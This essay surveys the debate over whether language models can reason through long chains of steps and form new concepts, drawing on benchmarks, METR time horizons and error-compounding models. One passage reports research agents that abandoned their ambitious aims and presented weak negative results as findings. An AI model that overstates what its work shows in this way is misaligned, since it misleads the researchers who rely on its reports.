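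Type B is hard to measure because a benchmark needs an answer key. Harth complained that models produce "utter nonsense" when asked something for which they have no stock answer. One example was DeepSeek's answer to a question about which interpretation of quantum mechanics takes the shortest program to describe. A reader replied that they would have given roughly the same answer. Both admitted that they weren't physicists, and they still disagreed after several long comments. Harth thought the answer was bad, while the reader saw glimmers of intelligence in it.

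### How a concept stores steps

Harth thinks people are, in some sense, remarkably bad at type A. They can still do work that implicitly takes hundreds or thousands of steps, because most of those steps are hidden in the concepts they use. He illustrates this with a two-sentence proof by OpenAI's GPT-4o about abelian groups. An abelian group is a collection of things that you can add in any order, such as the hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The theorem is that every such group with more than one member can be mapped into a certain standard group in a way that preserves addition and doesn't send everything to zero. If the standard group is the rotations of a circle, for example, each hour on the clock can become a turn of 30 degrees.

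GPT-4o's proof mentions a result called Pontryagin duality, adds that the standard group is an "injective cogenerator", and is finished. Somebody who lacked these concepts would have to build the map by hand:

1. Pick a member of the group other than zero and give it a rotation. If adding it to itself n times gives zero, one nth of a full turn works.
2. This fixes the rotation of every multiple of that member.
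3. Pick another member. If some multiple of it already has a rotation, the new member needs a rotation that produces that one when repeated. One always exists, because any rotation divides into equal parts.
4. Carry on until every member has a rotation. If the group is infinite, prove that the process can be completed.

The word "injective" combines steps 3 and 4 into a single property that mathematicians proved long ago. The definitions of a group and a map, and the rules for handling infinite collections, also rest on earlier work by mathematicians. Harth thinks GPT-4o could perhaps write similar proofs that it hadn't copied, but only because it "inherited 99% of the work". So a model that takes a thousand steps using inherited concepts may still get stuck in a field where nobody has found the right concepts.

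Byrnes made a related argument in the comments, though he prefers to describe this kind of reasoning as things building upon other things rather than as sequential. A child learns addition, then multiplication, which relies on addition, then the distributive law, which relies on both. Even getting around in the world and using tools requires many layers of such concepts. Byrnes says humans built these layers and handed them to language models "on a silver platter". He doubts that models like o3 could have built them from scratch, and doesn't expect any AI system to do so until the paradigm changes. Harth thinks forming concepts may be qualitatively harder than following a chain of inferences, but that the two are related closely enough for progress on one to be some evidence about the other.

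No individual person has built the whole tower of concepts, so expecting a model to do it sets a very high standard. A model that added one useful concept to the existing tower would be doing what most researchers hope to do.

### Why more training might not help

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, gives two reasons to doubt that models trained on problems with checkable answers will learn to solve other kinds. The first is that no program can grade a new concept or a choice of research direction the way one graded R1's answers. Ruthenis therefore expects reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for particular kinds of task, but to help little where answers are hard to verify. Aidan McLaughlin had already made this complaint about o1 and similar models in *The problem with reasoners*.

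Ruthenis's other reason concerns what models learn. He thinks they are good at problems whose solutions are in their training data, and at similar problems, but that people overestimate how far they generalise because nobody knows exactly what the data contains. As a long project goes on, it becomes less like anything in the data and more complicated to describe in terms of the patterns the model has memorised, so the model loses track of it. On this view, more training adds patterns and so extends the tasks a model can manage, but it never produces a general ability to keep track of a long project.

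Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI 2027 co-author, disagreed with Ruthenis in an online exchange. He suspected that memorised patterns and flexible problem-solving are two ends of a spectrum, and that models had been moving along it for years. He also doubted that people can stay on course indefinitely.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another sceptic, debated the question with Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Benson-Tilsen objects to reasoning from broad categories such as "research" or "programming". Adjusting the layout of a web page and inventing a new algorithm are both programming, but a system that can do the first may be far from able to do the second. He would see it as a fairly strong sign of general intelligence if a model came up with its own mathematical concepts, especially if mathematicians began taking them from its reasoning and using them in further work.

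Cole Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, argued that language models must lack some kind of mental function, because they knew far more than any human and yet had made no novel connection in any area of science. One reader replied that almost no humans have made such a discovery either, although they all have much the same brain. Demski had heard of a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis until a model explained what was going wrong and suggested a change that worked. The chemist searched for the idea online afterwards and couldn't find it. The story is second-hand and the discovery was small, but it would still be a counterexample to Wyeth's claim that there had been none.

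### Learning while thinking

Another possible obstacle is that models don't retain what they work out. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed when people use it. Reasoning changes only the text the model has written and its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text. In contrast, a person's brain changes over a month of thinking about a problem.

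Harth thinks that changing the activations is probably not enough to form and internalize a new concept, at least without room for a very large amount of text. But he considers this minor compared with the inability to do B and C at all. A reader commenting on his post thought that the difficulty with new concepts might be the main problem and that sequential reasoning was a distraction. The reader argued that reasoning models already reason perfectly well in sequence, as long as they have learnt the necessary concepts beforehand.

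The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that when he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad and he replaces them. After about four paragraphs, it has seen enough of his corrections to make good suggestions, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Condensing a long session into a summary only partly solves the problem. For example, a coding model may later undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

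Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe memory would be enough. If developers kept updating a model's weights by the present methods, he expects the model would slowly learn more of what is in the data but still wouldn't invent concepts and rework old ones as quickly as people do. He thinks those who expect otherwise are imagining how much memory helps their own thinking. People have a lot of other mental machinery that memory makes useful, and a model may not have it.

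### The test Ruthenis proposed

Kokotajlo wanted something to bet on that would happen well before an AI system invented a new field of science. Ruthenis suggested looking at how hard a research and development problem a model can solve as it gets more serial compute, which is computation spent on one continuous line of thought. He would move strongly towards Kokotajlo's view if three things were true:

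- The difficulty keeps rising, basically without limit, as serial compute increases.
- It rises much faster with serial compute than with parallel compute, which pays for many separate attempts.
- The model needs little or no extra human attention as it works for longer.

The condition about parallel compute is meant to exclude brute force. A developer can raise a score by running thousands of attempts and submitting the most common answer, and Ruthenis thought o3 might have got some of its results that way. A model can also use brute force within a single long chain of reasoning, by writing a possible proof, checking it, discarding it and writing another. So he told Kokotajlo that higher scores on mathematics benchmarks alone would not convince him. He would need to see that the model approached the problems strategically, or that the same thing happened in work that calls for research taste,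 the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

The best-known results of 2026 are mostly single scores, so they don't show how the difficulty of the problems models can solve rises with serial compute. They are more useful for testing the broader claim that models will get better at checkable reasoning and little else.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model it released in September 2026 scored 98%. Ruthenis didn't consider FrontierMath very difficult and had expected models to beat it by the end of 2025, but he wrote this before Tier 4 existed.

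Models have also solved problems that had no known answer. Two AI systems, Aristotle and Aletheia, have contributed solutions to numbers 205 and 1051 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI claims that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a network stays connected when you remove any single link, it has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

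If these solutions are sound, models are not limited to problems whose solutions are in their training data and "close neighbours" of those problems, unless "close neighbours" covers almost anything. But the solutions don't separate type A from type C. The conjecture uses only old concepts, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line, though it may be extremely hard to find. To find out whether the model formed a new concept, they would have to see whether the proof contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

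When a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether the Erdős solutions had changed his mind, he answered "very little" and said they were hard to evaluate. He had asked for new concepts before the reader brought up these results, so he wasn't changing his standard in response to them. But he added that even a new concept that interested mathematicians might not be much of a step towards general intelligence, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against his view.

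Wyeth, the supporter of Harth's who later conceded a bet, had committed himself more firmly. In February 2025, he wrote that a correct and reasonably interesting paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics, with a model as the main contributor, would completely change his mind. He didn't wait for such a paper before admitting, in a later review of that post, that he had underestimated reasoning models. He had also been too sceptical that reinforcement learning would work with the same techniques as text prediction. But he still saw no very convincing original insights from models, and thought his earlier view might still turn out to be right.

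In the same review, Wyeth called making a series of decisions, as in playing Pokémon, by far the biggest weakness of models. Those who blame models' lack of lasting memory had also cited Pokémon, because models kept getting stuck in loops. OpenAI now reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed.

### Games without instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning while thinking. It consists of 135 small, hand-designed games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and use what it has learnt on later levels. At least two people with no special training have solved each game.

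In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The failures look much like those Ruthenis and Byrnes describe. The models often saw what an action did but couldn't turn it into a general rule. They also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves on the wrong theory. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did, then kept the same theory on the second level and never recovered.

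Astra then scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules in a shorthand it developed.

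The higher score depends more on memory than on longer reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored under standard conditions with maximum reasoning. The reader who called sequential reasoning a red herring was therefore partly right. But the remedy was much simpler than a model whose weights keep changing. Astra's weights stayed fixed, and it learnt each game by keeping its earlier work.

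Of these results, the shorthand comes closest to type C, because the model had to find a useful way to describe a world it had never seen. Harth could object, as he did to the labelled cards, that writing rules in symbols is a familiar technique. The games are also small and respond to every action, so a player can test an idea quickly, whereas a researcher may have to wait months to learn whether a new concept is useful.

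### Software and research

Software allows a closer comparison because some programming tasks are easy to check and others aren't. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that models do best by far on large software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. The author gave models from early 2026 two projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, and got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them.

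The explanation is that a model can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this until the budget runs out. It makes many bad decisions along the way, but it can recover from most of them. Redwood distinguishes tasks that a model can check for itself from those that only its developers can check during training. Performance seems to drop much more from the first group to the second than from the second to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. This counts against Ruthenis's emphasis on training. If the main obstacle were the lack of a training reward, models should do nearly as well on tasks that developers can check as on tasks that the models can check themselves.

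The author also tried a problem in AI research where results were easy to check but people had already made most of the obvious improvements. The system made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Harth treats forming concepts as a special case of reasoning that is hard to check, but here a lack of ideas held the system back even though the results were easy to check. The evidence is one person's experience with a few tasks, most of which the author doesn't identify. But the same system did very well on one kind of work and poorly on another, which a single benchmark score can't show.

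Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

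The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original authors. However, they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were false and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

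The agents had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. Harth would predict a failure to assess ideas, but here the agents had an assessment and did too little with it. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, which is a poor result on Ruthenis's test, where a model should keep making progress as it gets more time to think.

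The experiment separates engineering from research judgement, and so checkable work from type B, more clearly than any of the mathematics results. It is less informative about new concepts. One of the papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark either paper received on the four qualities scored out of 4. Some of the failures were more mundane, such as ignoring the page limit. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were so bad that this doesn't matter much. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

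Both models are older than Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions, against Astra's 62.7%, so the research result could soon be out of date. Redwood found that taste and judgement were also improving, but substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks. If that continues, models will be able to do very long projects with clear tests of success well before they can be trusted to choose which projects to do.

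## Whether errors multiply as reasoning gets longer

Suppose a model gets 99 of every 100 reasoning steps right. If a single wrong step spoils the answer, it will get a 10-step argument right 90% of the time, a 100-step argument 37% of the time and a 1,000-step argument about once in 23,000 attempts. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, used this arithmetic to argue that language models are doomed.

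LeCun (2023) let e stand for the probability that any one token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun (2024) repeated the slide unchanged, while LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, added the words "assuming independence of errors". LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, leaves the formula out, which isn't a retraction. He still tells researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models, but his complaint there is that agents built on them choose actions without predicting the consequences.

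The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over whether its assumptions hold for real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the chance of an error is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, a model with a 1% error rate per token would have an even chance of having made an error after about 70 tokens.

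Reasoning models already write far more than that. DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero wrote chains of thousands of tokens and got 77.9% of its competition problems right. If a typical chain had 5,000 tokens and the model couldn't recover from errors, it could have made an error on at most about one token in 20,000. It probably made many more errors than that and corrected most of the ones that mattered.

The argument is more plausible for reasoning steps than for tokens, because a wrong inference usually does more damage than a badly chosen word. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its step accuracy, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ.

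### Small gains and long chains

In September 2025, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round. They asked how many steps a task can have before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level s. If H is that number of steps, then pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
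|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% lets a model complete a chain of reasoning about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length by about ten again, though accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete, even if the improvement looks small on a test of single steps.

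Sinha and colleagues also calculate the step accuracy a model would need for its chain to double in length at regular intervals. Starting from a single step at 50%, it needs 71% for two steps, 84% for four, 92% for eight, 96% for sixteen and 98% for thirty-two. The gain in accuracy needed for each doubling shrinks from 21 points to 2. A benchmark of short questions could therefore make progress seem to be ending just as models became able to do much longer tasks.

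Harth expects models to gain one step every so many months. According to the formula, he is right that difficulty grows exponentially with length at a fixed step accuracy. A model that gets 80% of steps right needs on average 25% more attempts for each step added to the problem. But at 99% it needs only 1% more, so the growth in difficulty slows as models improve. Models would gain steps one at a time only if each proportional cut in their error rate were smaller than the last. They would need to cut it by about a fifth to go from four steps to five, but by only 1% to go from 100 to 101. The formula doesn't guarantee that developers will keep halving the error rate on schedule, but it shows that steadily doubling the number of steps doesn't require ever larger improvements in step accuracy.

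### Adding up a list

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether errors behave this way, using a task so simple that models should fail only by losing track. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 57. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan, because the prompt contains the dictionary and the words come in order.

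The researchers first tried this on seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without letting them write any reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first total right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs, so most of the difficulty lay in keeping the total up to date while doing both. Larger models lasted more turns, although several smaller ones did the first step just as well.

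Accuracy at each turn fell as the task went on. If errors were independent, it would have been the same at turn 100 as at turn 1. The decline might have come from the growing length of the transcript or from the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers.

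A model continuing a text full of mistakes is likely to make another, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but were less accurate when the history contained wrong answers. pᵗ is too optimistic for such models, because each error lowers the accuracy of later steps.

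Training models to reason did solve the problem. In their reasoning mode, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not solve it. Asking models to recheck the total didn't reliably help either, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

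To see whether self-conditioning matters outside this task, the researchers read published records of AI agents failing at online shopping, simulated household chores and general office-style questions. They judged that about 33% of the shopping failures, 48% of the chore failures and 20% of the office-style failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step of a realistic task went wrong.

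### How many steps models can take in one go

In another experiment, each model received the whole list of words at once and had to give the final total. The researchers searched for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table applies the compounding formula to their results, as if every error were independent and never corrected.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
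|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without written reasoning | 6 or fewer | at least 1 in 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Harth's figure for DeepSeek's reasoning model was 4. Sinha and colleagues give the model every step, whereas a model solving one of Harth's puzzles has to find the steps itself, so the two numbers measure different things. But the experiment by Sinha and colleagues rules out one explanation of Harth's low number, that models lose track after a handful of steps. DeepSeek's reasoning model could carry out more than 100 prescribed steps but solved only two of Harth's ten private problems, so its main difficulty was probably finding the right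 steps.

The counts may also overstate how far models can reason in sequence. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in principle sum many of them in parallel within a single forward pass. The leading models had only 20 to 50 attempts at each length, too few to distinguish Grok 4's performance from Claude 4 Sonnet's.

For a more sequential test, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with two-by-two grids, called matrices, which the models had to multiply in a fixed order. Computer scientists generally believe that a network with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long chains. None of the models could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply substantially more with it. Each multiplication involves several lookups and sums, so the results aren't directly comparable with the counts for addition.

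### A few hard steps

Puzzles in which each move changes the position are a stricter test, because the model must know where the last move left the pieces before it can make the next one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used two of them. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With n pieces on each side, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. The researchers again gave the models the best strategy, so the models only had to carry it out.

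One method was to ask for each move in a separate prompt that contained the rules, the strategy and the current position, but no history. This stops earlier mistakes from causing new ones. It worked well in Tower of Hanoi, where OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step of puzzles with up to 12 disks. With error rates that low, the model can try each move several times and take the most common answer.

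In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, the models made almost no errors on most moves, but once the puzzle reached a certain size, they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Majority voting corrects occasional random errors, but it can make a consistent mistake more likely. Suppose a model gets each of 194 moves right 99.9% of the time and the one remaining move right 40% of the time. It will solve the whole puzzle in about 33% of attempts. If it tries each move 99 times and takes the majority answer, it will almost certainly get the 194 easy moves right. But if its wrong answers on the hard move agree with each other, the right answer will win that vote, and the model will solve the puzzle, only about 2% of the time.

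Pushkin and Abbé therefore asked the model to predict the next eight moves whenever its attempts at a move disagreed, so that a wrong choice might lead to an obvious contradiction while the model could still revise it. They also required its predictions to agree with moves it had already made. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side in 76% of runs, whereas it had failed beyond 11 pieces when each move was taken in isolation. GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. Different moves were hard for different models, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

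These results make average step accuracy much less informative. Two models with the same average can differ greatly if one makes rare random slips and the other always fails at the same point. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes similar patterns in AI agents that independent errors would not produce. Failures cluster at a particular stage of the work, and coding agents often show signs of trouble before they fail.

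Newer models still do worse as stages accumulate. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tests models on command-line tasks divided into successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Their success rates over all six segments were 47% and 16%. These rates match pᵗ, but that doesn't show that errors are independent. The per-segment averages are geometric means, so raising them to the sixth power gives the overall success rate whatever caused the failures.

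In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for working 3D scenes. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as much with 13 stages as it did on short tasks. Its score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex software, so the drop depends on the tools around a model as well as on the model itself.

### Half-lives and high reliability

Realistic tasks don't come divided into countable steps. In May 2025, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore applied the compounding formula to the human working times in METR's data. He proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that for every minute of human work in a task, it has the same chance of failing, however far it has got. If T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

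P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He thought such a pattern would suggest that long tasks have many parts, that failing any one part means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

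Under the model, an agent's horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of 19 minutes at 80%, 9 minutes at 90%, 52 seconds at 99% and 5 seconds at 99.9%. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. From the 59-minute estimate, the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is within the margin of error.

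People didn't fit the pattern as well. METR's human participants succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and over 20% of those that took twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so under a constant hazard their success rate would have fallen to about 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, which understates the gap. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, as Harth also believed, but warned that combining participants of different ability could produce the same curve.

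In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 0.5^((t ÷ T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. These values make a large difference for a 50% horizon of one hour.

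| | 6-minute task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 6% | almost 0% | 52 seconds |
| Models (k = 0.6) | 84% | 20% | 3% | 3 seconds |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 31% | 14% | 0.04 seconds |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis that the hazard rate is constant. Hamilton's curve has an extra parameter, k, and adding a parameter always improves a fit, but Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. If Hamilton's curve is right, models do better than Ord had thought on tasks well beyond their 50% horizon and worse on short ones.

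k also changed little as models improved. Newer models had lower hazards at every length, which stretched the whole curve without changing its shape. Hamilton's fits therefore showed no sign by early 2026 of the flatter decline that the single-skill view predicts, though estimates for individual models are noisy.

The fits are a poor guide to high reliability. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds but acknowledges that the data don't settle the choice. A factor of twenty is 4.3 doublings, which would take about a year and a half if horizons double every four months, or two and a half years if they double every seven. Both curves also extrapolate far beyond the data. The Weibull curve for people implies that they fail one in a hundred tasks lasting 0.04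 seconds, which can't be taken literally. Anyone forecasting when AI will be reliable enough for work that tolerates 1% failures, or for a plan that one failure would expose, has to choose a curve largely by assumption.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

Ord's reading of k has another problem, which he had pointed out himself in a 2025 footnote. METR's tasks may differ in difficulty per minute, and this can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 10 hours. The average success rate hardly falls, from 47% on one-hour tasks to 44% on two-hour tasks, because the model already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour. An observer who saw only the average might conclude that the model became less likely to fail as it went on, although its hazard was constant within each task.

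*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of this kind can rule out a rising hazard, however precise the data. So the lower k for people is not good evidence that they correct themselves better than models do.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. If the hazard is constant and two tasks are equally difficult per minute, a model is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task once, because both require two hours without failure. The two-hour task is easier than two one-hour runs if the hazard falls during a task, and harder if the hazard rises.

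Zhao made this comparison with METR's data. For five leading models in an earlier release, the results contradicted a falling hazard. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that difficulty per minute is unrelated to length and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. Researchers can't confirm these assumptions from METR's data. The hazard might appear to rise only because human time is a loose measure of difficulty. To find out, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

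Zhao's review of earlier work includes a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that is easier to interpret. They looked at models that attempted the same METR task several times. In 83% of the sets of attempts, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60%. The models failed mainly because they could do some tasks and not others, rather than through random slips that could happen on any task. Similarly, o4-mini could make most moves in Checkers Jumping but kept failing at the same few. So a longer task is harder partly because it is more likely to contain something the model can't do, even with repeated attempts.

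### Finding and undoing mistakes

All these formulas treat an error as final. Miranda proposes comparing them with a model that can recover. At each step, a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a model on the wrong track gets back with probability r. Over a long task, the share of the time it spends on the right track approaches

r ÷ (r + e)

If the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and a 10% chance of recovering at each step after an error, it has a 91% chance of being on track at the end, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. The formula pᵗ applies only without recovery, when the model would have a 0.004% chance of staying on track for 1,000 steps.

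This is optimistic, because a model never detects some of its mistakes, and those still compound. The important rate is therefore how often a model makes mistakes it can't find or undo, which may be only weakly related to its overall error rate.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made a similar objection to LeCun. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice and correct a wrong answer, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Another commenter replied that models have to learn recovery from examples. They should recover easily from grammatical slips, because the internet is full of slips followed by correct sentences. Recovering from a mistake in research should be much harder, since people rarely publish the false starts behind a scientific paper. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this problem because it can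 reward models for recovering from mistakes, at least where a program can check the result.

Recovery also depends on how a model chooses its actions. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, even in settings with fixed rules and no chance events. Agents that looked ahead and judged whole sequences of actions recovered wherever the first mistake occurred. Proof checkers and software tests, like the tests that helped models recover in Redwood Research's software projects, can expose an error before it does harm. A model has no such protection when it takes an action it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or doing something that alerts its supervisors. If a plan has several steps of that kind, the probabilities of getting each one right still multiply.

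## How fast the length of completed tasks has grown

In February 2025, a leading AI model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A year later, the best model could complete about half of those that take about twelve hours. Both figures come from METR, whose series of time horizons is the best available check on the forecasts that Harth and his readers made.

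### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks that a program can score. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected over 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. When a task had no usable times, researchers estimated its length.

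Each model attempts each task about eight times without human help. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes people, and β determines how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β was close to 1. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

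METR (2026) describes a horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because many people could divide up the problems. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Horizons are therefore more relevant to sequential reasoning than hours of work in general are, though the tasks still include plenty of routine reading and typing.

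### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR retested many models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first six values below come from that work, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last two come from later updates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
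| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

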